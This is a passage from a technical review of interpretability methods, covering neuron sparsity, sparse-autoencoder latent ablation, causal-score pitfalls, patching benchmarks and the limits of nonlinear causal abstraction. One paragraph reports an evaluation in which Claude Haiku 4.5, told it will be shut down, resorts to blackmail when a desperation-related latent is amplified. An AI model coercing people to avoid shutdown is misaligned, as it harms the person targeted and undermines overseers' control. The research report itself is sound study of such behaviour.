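| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons that a model needs falls with size in all four families, for instance from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. But a researcher would still have to explain more neurons for each token in larger models, because the total number of neurons grows faster than the share falls. Gemma 3's total grows 36-fold over the same range.

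inneratom-ai also recalculated the figure for Goodfire's model. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, but they left the shared expert whole. Counting its neurons raises the share to about 18%. If one ranks all active neurons together, 12% are enough for the same loss. The broad result survives, but that model looks less sparse than the original figure suggests.

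The router may also make expert neurons look more selective than they are. These neurons appear to fire strongly on few distinct tokens, but researchers usually measure them only on tokens the router has already sorted. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai have not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

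These counts are much larger than the 200 neurons that were enough for subject–verb agreement, but the experiments measured different things. Arora and colleagues measured only the preference for one verb form over another and held the remaining neurons at their averages, which preserves whatever the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb should come next. The ablations by Goodfire and inneratom-ai set the remaining neurons to zero and measured the prediction of every token in ordinary text. A model may need hundreds of thousands of neurons to predict a word but only a few hundred to choose between "has" and "have".

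## Dictionary latents: what activates and what causes

A neuron's activation and output vector are parts of the model, while a dictionary latent's belong to a separate network that researchers train afterwards. This makes it harder to say what an intervention on a latent reveals about the model.

### Two ways to remove a latent

An SAE computes latents from an activation h and rebuilds an approximation ĥ from them. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, stress that each latent has two vectors with different roles. The encoder vector reads from the activation and determines whether the latent fires. The decoder vector, d_i for latent i, is what the latent writes when it fires. If f_i is the latent's activation, b the decoder's bias and e the reconstruction error, then

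h = b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + e

A researcher can ablate latent i by setting f_i to zero, decoding again and putting the result in place of h. She can also leave h as it is and subtract f_i d_i from it:

edited reconstruction = h − e − f_i d_i

edited activation = h − f_i d_i

The first edit discards the reconstruction error and the second keeps it. Suppose that h is (3, 1), the bias is zero and two latents fire. One has activation 2 and decoder vector (1, 0), the other has activation 1 and decoder vector (0.6, 0.8). The reconstruction is then (2.6, 0.8) and the error is (0.4, 0.2). If later layers simply add the two coordinates, ablating the second latent gives these results:

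| What later layers receive | Value | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Original activation | (3, 1) | 4.0 |
| Reconstruction with both latents | (2.6, 0.8) | 3.4 |
| Reconstruction without the second latent | (2, 0) | 2.0 |
| Original activation minus the second latent's vector | (2.4, 0.2) | 2.6 |

The latent contributes 1.4 to the output. Comparing the edited reconstruction with the original run gives 2.0, because the edited run also drops the reconstruction error, which accounts for the other 0.6. Comparing the edited reconstruction with the unedited one gives 1.4, but only because the later computation in this example is linear. Liu and Deng describe zeroing a latent and subtracting its vector as equivalent, which is true only if the experimenter adds the error back.

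Steering adds a chosen multiple of d_i to h, so it also keeps the error. A patch that adds d_i times the difference in f_i between two prompts keeps it too.

Keeping the error has a drawback too, because the error can hold information about the prompt. If a researcher patches every latent from prompt A into prompt B and keeps B's error, later layers receive ĥ_A + e_B, so any part of a concept that the SAE fails to reconstruct stays at its value from B.

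### A kernel of more than 31,000 dimensions

An SAE's decoder resembles an MLP's down-projection but is far wider. For an SAE with 32,000 latents trained on GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream, the decoder's kernel has at least 31,232 dimensions, or 97.6% of the latent space. For the down-projection in one of the model's MLP layers, the kernel makes up at least 75% of the hidden activation space.

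Suppose a researcher ran DAS on the latents and learned a direction v. With Δf as the difference in latent activations between two prompts and W_d as the decoder matrix, patching along v would change the rebuilt activation by

(v·Δf) W_d v = Σ_i Σ_j v_i v_j Δf_i d_j

As in an MLP layer, the terms with different i and j let variation in one latent move the activation along another latent's decoder vector. This SAE has about a billion of these cross terms, more than 100 times as many as an MLP layer in GPT-2 small.

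Suppose a dictionary has three latents with decoder vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1). From one prompt to another, the first two latents' activations each rise by 2, and the third stays at zero. The two changes cancel, so the rebuilt activation is the same on both prompts. Patching along (1, 1, √2)/2 still changes it by (0, 1.41), because the difference in the first two latents makes the patch activate the third. In a sparse dictionary, most latents are zero on any given prompt but would change the rebuilt activation if a patch moved them. Patching along an arbitrary learned direction is therefore no safer in latent space than in a wide MLP layer.

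Patching a single latent changes the activation by Δf_i d_i, with no cross terms. Using a mask to replace only some latents changes the activation by the sum of those latents' terms. The experiments below use one of these two interventions, so they avoid the mechanism behind the spurious direction in MLP 8.

The decoder's kernel still causes an ambiguity that neurons don't have, because different codes can produce the same activation. If a dictionary contains the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2, it can express the activation (1, 1) as the sum of the first two or as √2 times the third. Ablating the latent for (1, 0) removes half of the activation's content under the first code but nothing under the second. The encoder determines which code is used, and its training balances accurate reconstruction against sparsity without regard to which vectors later layers treat as separate.

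### Scores based on activations

To find latents for a behaviour, researchers often rank them by how closely their activations follow it across many prompts, then steer or ablate the top-ranked ones. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that such observational scores do not in general determine what steering or ablating a latent will do.

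The three-unit network from earlier shows why. Its hidden values are (x, 0, x) and its output is 2h_2 + h_3. Across inputs, h_1 and h_3 correlate perfectly with the output, while h_2 is always 0 and so correlates with nothing. But raising h_1, h_2 or h_3 by 1 changes the output by 0, 2 or 1 respectively. Observing the hidden values therefore can't distinguish h_1, which has no effect on the output, from h_3, which does, and can't reveal that h_2 has any effect.

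The proof generalises this case. Let F be the computation from the patched site to the output, x_1 any activation that occurs in normal runs and ζ a direction along which normal activations never vary. Now compare F with

F_ζ(x) = F(x) + ζ·(x − x_1)

F_ζ adds to F a term that is zero on every normal activation, so on those activations both functions give the same outputs, correlations, class differences and probe weights. However, an edit Δ that extends along the dormant direction ζ changes F_ζ by ζ·Δ more than it changes F, and this extra amount can have any size and either sign. This result holds for any observational score the researcher uses.

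When a model's weights are available, gradients remove the ambiguity because they give the slope in every direction, including those along which normal activations never vary. Guo and colleagues estimate an edit's effect by averaging Δ·∇F over prompts, the same first-order estimate that attribution patching uses.

They compared this estimate with a linear probe on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. The eleven tasks included recalling capitals, giving antonyms and simple arithmetic. The probe predicts the log-probability of the answer from how far the activation at the last token extends along the latent's decoder vector. The researchers then ablated single latents, keeping the SAE's error, and checked how often each method had predicted the right sign:

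| Model | Gradient | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% |

The probe scored below the 50% expected by chance, partly because a prediction of zero counted as wrong. It uses only the last token, so it predicts zero for any latent that fires only at earlier tokens. On GPT-2 and the Gemma models, the probe estimated practically zero effect for about a third of the tested latents.

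Guo and colleagues split the probe's error exactly into three terms:

- Other parts of the activation move with the latent in normal text but stay fixed when someone edits only that latent. The edit may also act at positions that the probe doesn't read.
- The model's response is curved, so a line fitted across prompts has a different slope from the model's average local response.
- Ablation removes a different amount on each prompt, and it may remove most where the model is especially sensitive or insensitive.

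The probe's weights were wrong in size as well as in sign. When the researchers steered latents by a small amount, the typical effect matched the gradient estimate almost exactly, while the probe's weight was roughly 130 to 400 times too large. Picking latents with large probe weights exaggerated the gap, but the gap was also wide for latents picked by another method.

Gradient estimates have limits too. They had the right sign for nearly all latents when the steering step equaled the latent's highest observed activation. At five times that step, most estimates were off by more than half. Even at the smaller step, they identified the latent with the strongest steering effect in only 16 of 28 comparisons. That was still much better than the original discovery score (three) or the size of the probe's weight (one).

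For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the latent that the discovery method ranked first barely changed this probability, while ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though the edit to the top-ranked latent was four times as large. Guo and colleagues chose this example afterwards to illustrate the effect, so it can't be used to estimate how common such reversals are.

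Selecting latents by correlation can still find groups that have a causal effect. In *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) selected latents whose activations rise with how story-like a text is. In three models, they ablated between 695 and 2,529 of these latents together. The resulting increase in loss correlated with how story-like the text was (0.83 to 0.86), while ablating random sets of the same size produced almost no correlation.

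Some of this selectivity follows from how the latents were selected, because removing a latent's contribution can have an effect only on texts where the latent fires. The random sets matched the selected ones in number but not in how strongly they fired. The experiment is good evidence that the selected latents contribute something as a group, but it doesn't show which of them do.

Liu and Deng used a stricter control. They used the weights alone to predict which output tokens a latent promotes, and classed the latent as "semantic" if those tokens formed a coherent cluster. They then compared the effect of ablating each semantic latent with that of ablating a non-semantic latent from the same layer that fired at the same position and had a decoder vector of matching length. The semantic latent had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs at each tested layer, with a median logit change of 0.8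 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. They measured the logit of the token that the semantic latent was predicted to promote most, so the result confirms that latent's direct effect on the output but doesn't rule out other effects of the controls. Only about a quarter of the latents in the Gemma models met the criterion. The others may act on later layers without promoting any particular word.

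### Two latents for "green"

Two latents can match on every usual description and still have different effects. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) give an example from Anthropic in the May issue of *Circuits Updates*. They asked a model for the colour of grass and examined two latents of a cross-layer transcoder, the kind of dictionary that attribution graphs use. Both latents fired on the same token and lay in similar middle layers. Both had "green" among the texts that activated them most and among the output tokens they promoted.

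Inhibiting one of the two latents changed the answer to the grass question from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting the other left it unchanged. The second latent feeds later latents that handle colour codes in programming. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, inhibiting this second latent changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. The latent represents green, but it affects the output only in some contexts. If the researchers had used only the grass question, they would have classed it as having no causal role.

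Goel and colleagues therefore tested whether a latent's connections help to predict its effect. They ranked the later latents it feeds by connection weight, adjusted for how often the latents fire together. They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. In each group, inhibiting only one latent changed the model's output on a given prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the latents by how likely each was to be that one. A score of 0 means it always put the right latent first, and a random order would average 0.5.

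| Information about each latent | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the output tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and the later latents it feeds | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With five candidates, this improvement moves the right latent's average rank from about 2.8 to about 2.4. The usual descriptions are hardly better than guessing here, but the researchers chose groups of latents that looked alike, which makes the test harder than an ordinary search. They call these results preliminary, and ten groups are too few for precise estimates.

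They also applied the method to latents related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. In a test scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and has material it could use to blackmail the person responsible. Only one candidate latent fed later latents about acting on desperation, while the others fed latents about discussing it. Amplifying that latent made the model resort to blackmail, and amplifying the others had no effect.

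### Patching one attribute of a city

To show that a set of latents represents a concept, it isn't enough to show that they affect the output. Patching them should also change that concept and leave related ones alone. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dataset for testing this on cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations.

Suppose a researcher wants to patch only the continent of a city. If she takes the values from "Tokyo is a large city" and puts them into "Paris is in the continent of", the model should output "Asia". If she puts the same values into "People in Paris speak", it should still output "French". The *cause* score is the share of patches that change the chosen attribute as intended, and the *isolation* score is the share that leave the other attributes intact. The final score is their average.

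Huang and colleagues patched the residual stream of Llama 2 7B at the last token of the entity's name and reported the best layer for each method. Principal components are the directions along which activations vary most. Raw coordinates are the 4,096 numbers that make up the stream.

| Patched part | How the researchers chose it | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | no choice needed | 40.5% | 39.5% |
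| Principal components | classifier | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| SAE latents | classifier | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Raw coordinates | interventions | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| DAS subspace | interventions | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| DAS subspace, also trained for isolation | interventions | 60.1% | 65.6% |

A patch that does nothing would score about 50%, because it never changes the chosen attribute but leaves all the others intact. SAE latents score slightly below that, and raw coordinates score close to it.

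The latents were at a disadvantage for two reasons. A linear classifier selected them by their activations, without any intervention. The experimenters also patched in the SAE's reconstruction without its error term, which can damage attributes that the patch should leave alone. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the SAE becomes less faithful to the model as this error grows.

### The same comparison with better controls

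The *MIB* benchmark removes both handicaps. Mueller and colleagues used the same method to select SAE latents, principal components and raw coordinates, training a mask on interventions in each case. After every SAE edit, they also added back the SAE's reconstruction error on the prompt receiving the patch.

The tasks include multiple-choice questions about colours stated in the prompt, easy science questions from a dataset called ARC, two-digit addition and part of the RAVEL data on cities. Each one has variables that a patch should transfer, such as the position of the right choice or whether an addition carries a one. The site is again the residual stream, at the last token or one other relevant token. The table gives the IIA for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over its layers:

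| Variable | DAS | Raw coordinates | Principal components | SAE latents | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour question: position of the answer | 77% | 66% | 53% | 58% | 46% |
| Colour question: letter of the answer | 94% | 86% | 65% | 80% | 77% |
| Science question: position of the answer | 74% | 69% | 72% | 55% | 47% |
| Science question: letter of the answer | 88% | 85% | 84% | 74% | 68% |
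| Addition: carried one | 54% | 47% | 37% | 38% | 35% |
| City: continent | 75% | 68% | 62% | 64% | 53% |
| City: country | 58% | 53% | 48% | 50% | 47% |
| City: language | 63% | 58% | 53% | 55% | 47% |

DAS scores highest for every variable, and raw coordinates score higher than SAE latents each time. Selecting latents better and keeping the SAE's reconstruction error did not put the latents ahead. Layer averages for Gemma 2 2B look similar, although at the best layer the latents beat raw coordinates by one point for continent and for language. Gemma's scores for the carry-the-one variable differ between two versions of the paper, with a best DAS result of 35% in one version and 69% in the other.

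Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE latents are no better than "neurons", by which they mean raw coordinates of the residual stream. They did not test neurons in the MLP hidden activations. Arora and colleagues did, and found circuits about as small as those made of SAE latents.

Raw coordinates do surprisingly well, given that nothing in the architecture encourages concepts to line up with them. One likely reason is that the masks were trained without a size penalty, so a mask could select hundreds of coordinates that together covered most of the relevant subspace. The benchmark therefore measures how well a method can control a variable. It doesn't measure how few units the method needs, although needing few units is the main reason to use a sparse dictionary.

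Half of the tests on cities require no change, so a patch that does nothing would again score about 50%. Averaged over layers, the latents score 50% for country, which is no better than doing nothing, and 64% for continent, a modest success. These averages include layers where the variable is not yet, or no longer, at the patched token. At the best layer, DAS reaches 83% for continent and the latents reach 72%.

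Mueller and colleagues didn't test SAEs on indirect object identification, where the intervention site was the output of the S-inhibition heads. A mask over raw values had nearly the same error as DAS for the position signal (2.22 against 2.20) but a higher error for the name (2.35 against 2.08).

### Why DAS has an advantage

DAS learns its directions from the same kind of intervention that the benchmark uses as a test. An SAE learns its latents only by reconstructing activations, and the mask can only keep or replace each latent. If the best direction for a variable lies between two latents, DAS can use that direction but the mask cannot. Mueller and colleagues are not surprised that DAS performs better, and they treat DAS as a standard against which to measure unsupervised methods.

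The *RAVEL* results show how much the score depends on the training objective. Ordinary DAS is trained only to change the chosen attribute. When Huang and colleagues also trained it to leave other attributes unchanged, its score on new prompts rose from 57.3% to 65.6% with the same model and site.

A high score on new prompts shows that the subspace controls the variable reliably, but not that the model uses exactly those directions in normal runs. Patching the residual stream removes the bypass at that token, and tests that require no change rule out a patch that copies everything. Even so, a learned direction can have a larger effect when patched than its normal variation produces, as Tanyel and Ayvaz found in the residual stream. A lower score for SAE latents doesn't show that they are artefacts, since a latent can correspond to something the model uses without matching the variable the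 researcher named.

None of the five supervised methods that Huang and colleagues tested could fully separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude. These methods had different training objectives, so they probably all failed because the model represents the attributes in each pair together.

Later entries to the benchmark widened the lead of supervised methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports two new methods for causal variables, both from one team and both nonlinear extensions of DAS. The simpler method raised the layer average in Llama from 75% to 84% for continent, from 58% to 70% for country and from 63% to 72% for language. It did not improve the result for the carried one (53% against 54%). Neither method used SAE latents.

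Arad and colleagues warn that a nonlinear method may itself learn the variable instead of finding it in the model. Earlier work had shown that sufficiently flexible maps can locate almost any variable, including ones the model doesn't contain. The risk is the same as with an optimiser that can combine directions in a large kernel, and a higher IIA doesn't show whether the method found the variable or learned it. Running the same search on a network that hasn't learned the task would be a better check. The more flexible of the two methods did no better overall than the simpler one, which is somewhat reassuring.

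### Edits at several layers

Most of these experiments edit one layer at a time. Researchers who want to remove a concept completely may edit latents at several layers, as Liu and colleagues did with the latents for story-like text. But the dictionaries at those layers overlap, because the residual stream carries most of its content forward.

Suppose a concept has strength 3 in the stream at layer 6 and reaches layer 12 unchanged. An SAE at each layer has a latent for the concept, and the two latents have the same decoder vector. Ablating the first latent removes the concept from layer 6 onwards. If the researcher then ablates the second latent by subtracting the activation it had in the original run, the concept's strength becomes −3. If she recomputes the second latent after the first edit, it is already zero and the second edit does nothing. Ablating either latent alone removes the concept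 from everything after layer 12, so adding the two separate effects counts the same loss twice.

In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of interaction in Pythia-1.4B. They replaced the activations at four layers at once with SAE reconstructions and compared the increase in loss with the sum of the increases from replacing one layer at a time. With ordinary SAEs, the joint increase was much smaller than the sum, as in the example, and especially so when few latents could fire per token.

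Their alternative trains each later SAE only on what the earlier layer cannot predict. If x is an earlier layer and y a later one, they fit a matrix A and a vector c and then train the SAE on the residual

r_y = h_y − (A h_x + c)

The rebuilt h_y is the sum of the SAE's output and the prediction from the rebuilt h_x. On Pythia, this made the joint effect much closer to the sum of the separate effects when at least 80 latents could fire per token. The new SAEs reconstructed less of the activation's variance than ordinary ones (78–86% against 82–90%), but with enough active latents they preserved the model's predictions better. The size of a reconstruction error is therefore a poor guide to how much it affects the output.

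A second problem with editing several layers is that, after the first replacement, every later SAE receives an activation that differs from those it was trained on. Poduval and colleagues measured the effect in Gemma 2 9B. When each of their SAEs received the activation from an untouched run, the model's loss rose by only 0.03 to 0.06. When each received the activation that resulted from the earlier replacements, the loss rose by 0.74 to 1.09. Ordinary SAEs raised it about twice as much in the second case, by 1.59 to 2.37. An increase of 1.59 means that the model typically gives the right next token only about a fifth of its former probability.

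The new method does not help with every task. In one test on Pythia, researchers ablated latents tied to a misleading attribute and checked whether a classifier stopped relying on it. Ordinary SAEs usually did better than the new method. With both kinds of SAE, ablating a fixed number of latents in each of the four layers always gave a worse result than ablating that number in total. Ablating per layer removes four times as many latents, so the number of layers may not be the only cause of the worse result.

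The figures for Gemma come from full replacement, which discards the reconstruction error at every layer. If a researcher subtracts only the chosen latents' vectors and leaves the rest of each activation unchanged, the errors don't accumulate, and a run without edits matches the original model exactly. Latents at different layers can still overlap, however. To detect this, she has to ablate the latents at each layer separately as well as together, as researchers do with attention heads that back each other up.

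## Two controls: normal states and random networks

An SAE works worse when earlier edits give it activations unlike those in its training data. Any patch can cause the same problem for the model's own layers, because a patch combines values from two runs that may never occur together. Before drawing conclusions from a successful patch, a researcher can check whether the patched state resembles one that the model reaches without intervention. She can also repeat the search for a variable on a network that cannot have learned it, to see whether the search still succeeds.

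### Exchanging coordinates creates new states

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues proved that exchanging single coordinates between natural activations must sometimes produce an unnatural one. Suppose the activations for one class fill a disc with centre (10, 20) and radius 5. The source run has the activation (15, 20) and the run that receives the patch has (10, 25), both on the edge of the disc. Copying the first coordinate from the source run gives (15, 25), which lies 7.07 from the centre, about 41% more than the radius.

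In general, let u be the source's offset from the centre and v the offset of the run that receives the patch. The patched vector then lies at a distance of

√(u_1² + v_2²)

For a disc of radius r, each of the two squared coordinates can be as large as r², so an exchange can produce a vector as far as r√2 from the centre. If activations cover the disc evenly, only about 9% of random pairs produce a vector outside it. The only convex region that no exchange can leave is a box with sides parallel to the axes, because in any other convex region the range of one coordinate depends on the others. DAS rotates the activations before exchanging coordinates, but a rotated disc is still a disc, so exchanges can still produce vectors outside it.

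A patch that creates an unnatural state can still identify the right unit, as in the three-unit network from earlier. The network's hidden values are (x, 0, x), and h_3 is the unit that carries the input to the output. Patching h_3 from x = 5 into x = 1 gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces.

Grant and colleagues also measured the shift for three common methods in the residual stream of language models:

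- Mean-difference patching adds the average difference between two conditions to an activation. They applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in an experiment on how the model tracks which attribute belongs to which entity.
- For SAE reconstruction, they used an SAE for layer 25 of the same model.
- For Boundless DAS, they repeated a main result of the original paper in a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters.

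They compared natural and patched activations using earth mover's distance, roughly the smallest average distance that the points of one cloud must move to match the other. With all three methods, the patched activations were farther from the natural ones than two natural samples were from each other. For the SAE, the shift is the reconstruction error, which a researcher can add back. The other two shifts come from the edits themselves. Both of those methods change behaviour very reliably, so task accuracy does not reveal the shifts.

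### When a shift matters

A shift does no harm if later computation ignores it. For a function ψ and a set X of activations, Grant and colleagues define the behavioural null-space as all vectors v for which

ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X

If ψ is a matrix, this space is its kernel. If ψ is the rest of the network, the space also includes shifts that nonlinear steps remove. For example, when later layers use only the sign of a value, raising it from 2 to 9 doesn't change the output, even if 9 never occurs in normal runs.

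The verdict depends on which function one chooses, and so on the claim that the patch is supposed to support. The three-unit network computes 2h_2 + h_3. Two different patches from x = 5 into x = 1 give the output 5:

| State | h_1 | 2h_2 | h_3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run on x = 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| After patching h_3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| After patching (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

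Both patched states differ from the normal state on 5 only by a vector in the kernel of the output weights, so checking the final output alone can't reveal the difference. Both shifts are harmless if the claim is only about the output, but the second is misleading if the claim is about how the input reaches the output, because h_2 now supplies most of a value that normally comes from h_3.

Grant and colleagues call a shift pernicious if it recruits a route that is unused in normal runs. They illustrate this with a layer of three units that reads an activation (a, b, c, d):

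unit 1 = ReLU(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(b − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(a + b − c − d)

The network answers "A" if the sum of the three is positive. Each class has two natural activations, and the average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the activations of class B turns both answers into "A":

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
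| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch succeeds every time, but on the first B activation it works entirely through unit 3, which no natural input activates. On the second, it works through unit 1, as a normal A input can.

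One proposed safeguard is to move the patched vector to the nearest point between natural activations of the intended class. In this example, that point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for both patched vectors. The sum there is zero, so the network no longer outputs "A". Grant and colleagues take this as confirmation that the original effect came from the unnatural state. But this point is also the average of the two natural A activations, and the network doesn't classify it as A, so a point between natural states isn't necessarily natural itself. The safeguard removes both the effect that used a normal unit and the one that didn't.

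Unnatural activity can also go unnoticed until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the network with an answer C, whose score is unit 3's activation plus k − 1, where k is a context value. In normal runs unit 3 is inactive, and C wins only if k is above 1.25. After the patch to the first B activation, unit 3 is at 0.5, and C wins if k is above 0.75. An experimenter who tested the patch only at k = 0 would see the expected answer and miss that the same patch produces C at k = 1.

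Single neurons are not exempt. In another of the paper's examples, the output is

h_1 − h_2 + ½h_3 + ½h_4

and h_1 always equals h_2, so the two cancel. The activation (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 1 and (3, 3, −1, −1) gives −1. Patching only h_2 from the second run into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and an output of −1, exactly the source's answer, although h_1 and h_2 together have no effect in normal runs. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models.

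### Training a search to stay near natural states

To reduce these shifts, Grant and colleagues add a term to the training objective of DAS. For each patch, the hypothesis implies which values the variables should have afterwards. The researchers find natural activations with those values, average them if there are several, and penalise the patched vector ĥ for its distance from the result, h_CL:

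L_CL = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

The full objective is the usual DAS loss plus ε times this term. In the Boundless DAS experiment, small values of ε reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering IIA. Suitable natural activations were rare in the original data, so the researchers generated extra prompts to obtain them.

They also tested a version that penalises distance only within the subspaces assigned to variables. The test used artificial activations with two meaningful dimensions and 16 noise dimensions, and a small network that sorted them into ten classes. Training on this penalty alone reduced the distance along the meaningful dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 99%. When they learned the subspaces on one group of classes and tested them on another, the penalty gave better results than the usual loss.

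Across 30 training runs, larger shifts went with lower IIA on the new classes (R² = 0.73). The runs used three different objectives, so some of the correlation may reflect other differences between the objectives.

The penalty treats harmless and pernicious shifts alike, and a small shift can still activate a dormant unit. The size of a change limits how much damage it can do but doesn't determine how much it does, as with the bound on a head's interaction with its bypass. Grant and colleagues have no general method for telling which shifts undermine a given claim. They recommend that researchers report any shift outside the null-space and test patches in varied contexts.

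A patch that produces a perfectly natural state can still fail to show how the model computes its answer. For example, patching the final token's whole residual stream after the last block produces a natural state but only copies the finished answer.

### A flexible enough map fits almost any algorithm

DAS is part of causal abstraction, a framework in which a network implements an algorithm if interventions on the network's activations have the same effects as matching interventions on the algorithm's variables. To match the two, researchers use an invertible map from activations to new coordinates. DAS restricts this map to rotations, although causal abstraction does not require that.

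Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction the definition excludes almost nothing. A perfect map exists between any algorithm and any network under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
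4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one spare neuron in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

In the proof, the map does all the computation attributed to the network. Since each activation identifies its input, the map can compute the algorithm's variable for that input and store its value in one coordinate, while the remaining coordinates still identify the input. After an exchange, the coordinates specify an input and a new value for the variable, which together determine the algorithm's answer. The inverse map then only has to return an activation that makes the network give this answer, and the third assumption guarantees that one exists.

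Sutter and colleagues also trained reversible neural networks as maps, because proving that a map exists doesn't show that it can be learned from data. In their simplest task, a network receives two pairs of vectors and outputs true if the vectors are equal in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, IIA for the two equality variables fell sharply in the third layer of a trained network, which suggests that the variables are easiest to find earlier. With nonlinear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the kind of map. The most complex maps reached more than 80% IIA even on networks with random weights.

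The next experiment used indirect object identification in Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The variable was the order of the names, and the site was a middle layer. The largest model begins to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map reached nearly perfect IIA at every stage of the model's training, including before it began. Linear maps came close to this only in the fully trained model.

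Another experiment used networks whose algorithms were known. If P, Q and R are three equalities, then "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" always gives the same answer as "Q and (P or R)", but the two formulas have different intermediate steps. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to store the steps of the first formula in its second layer, and another to store those of the second. With linear maps, the correct algorithm scored about 100% at that layer, while the incorrect one scored about 75% in one network and 65% in the other. These differences almost disappeared with nonlinear maps.

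### What held-out data can rule out

The obvious defence is that such maps overfit, and Sutter and colleagues agree that their proof describes an extreme form of overfitting. In the main experiment on Pythia, the training and test data shared names but no sentences. When the test used new names, even complex maps failed on the random 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the nonlinear map still aligned perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well.

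This strongly supports testing on new entities, which critics of the single-fact experiments had also recommended. But held-out data helps only if it differs from the training data in something the map could have memorised. In the equality tasks, flexible maps scored highly on random networks even though the test inputs were new random vectors. There the map can learn a general rule for comparing vectors and apply it to new inputs. Testing on held-out names can detect a map that has memorised names, but not one that has learned to compute the variable itself.

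Another defence is to keep the maps linear. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) connects this choice to the broader question of which operations on a network may count as evidence that it implements an algorithm. They report no known case of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks do so when they memorise sequences.

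As evidence against linearity, Sutter and colleagues cite findings that language models represent days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. Geiger, Harding and Icard classify circular features as multidimensional linear features. Their reading seems right for patching, because a circle fits in a plane and DAS can swap a whole plane.

Restricting the maps to linear ones narrows the search but doesn't rule out spurious results. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, even linear maps sometimes had an IIA above the network's own accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task too. The spurious direction in MLP 8 of GPT-2 small also came from a linear search. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes restricting the maps further with falsifiable constraints from linguistic theory.

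### How surprising is a successful search?

A successful intervention is weaker evidence when the search had more ways to find one. In the trained equality network, for instance, IIA rose with both the width of the nonlinear map and the number of coordinates it could exchange.

A rough calculation shows how large the effect can be for linear searches. With Δ as the difference between the two activations and w as the gradient of the output, the first-order effect of patching along a unit vector v, (v·Δ)(v·w), is at most

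½(‖Δ‖‖w‖ + Δ·w)

Suppose that a site plays no part in a behaviour, so that Δ and w point in unrelated random directions. The typical effects, as shares of ‖Δ‖‖w‖, are then:

| What the researcher patches | Site with 768 values | Site with 3,072 values |
|---|---|---|
| One direction chosen in advance | 0.13% | 0.03% |
| The best single coordinate | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| The whole activation | 3.6% | 1.8% |
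| The best of all directions | 50% | 50% |

Enlarging the site reduces the chance effect of a direction chosen in advance, but not of one picked by an optimiser. At the larger site, the best direction has an effect about 1,500 times that of a direction chosen in advance and nearly 30 times that of the whole activation. A large effect would therefore be surprising for a direction chosen in advance, but is expected after an unrestricted search on one pair of prompts.

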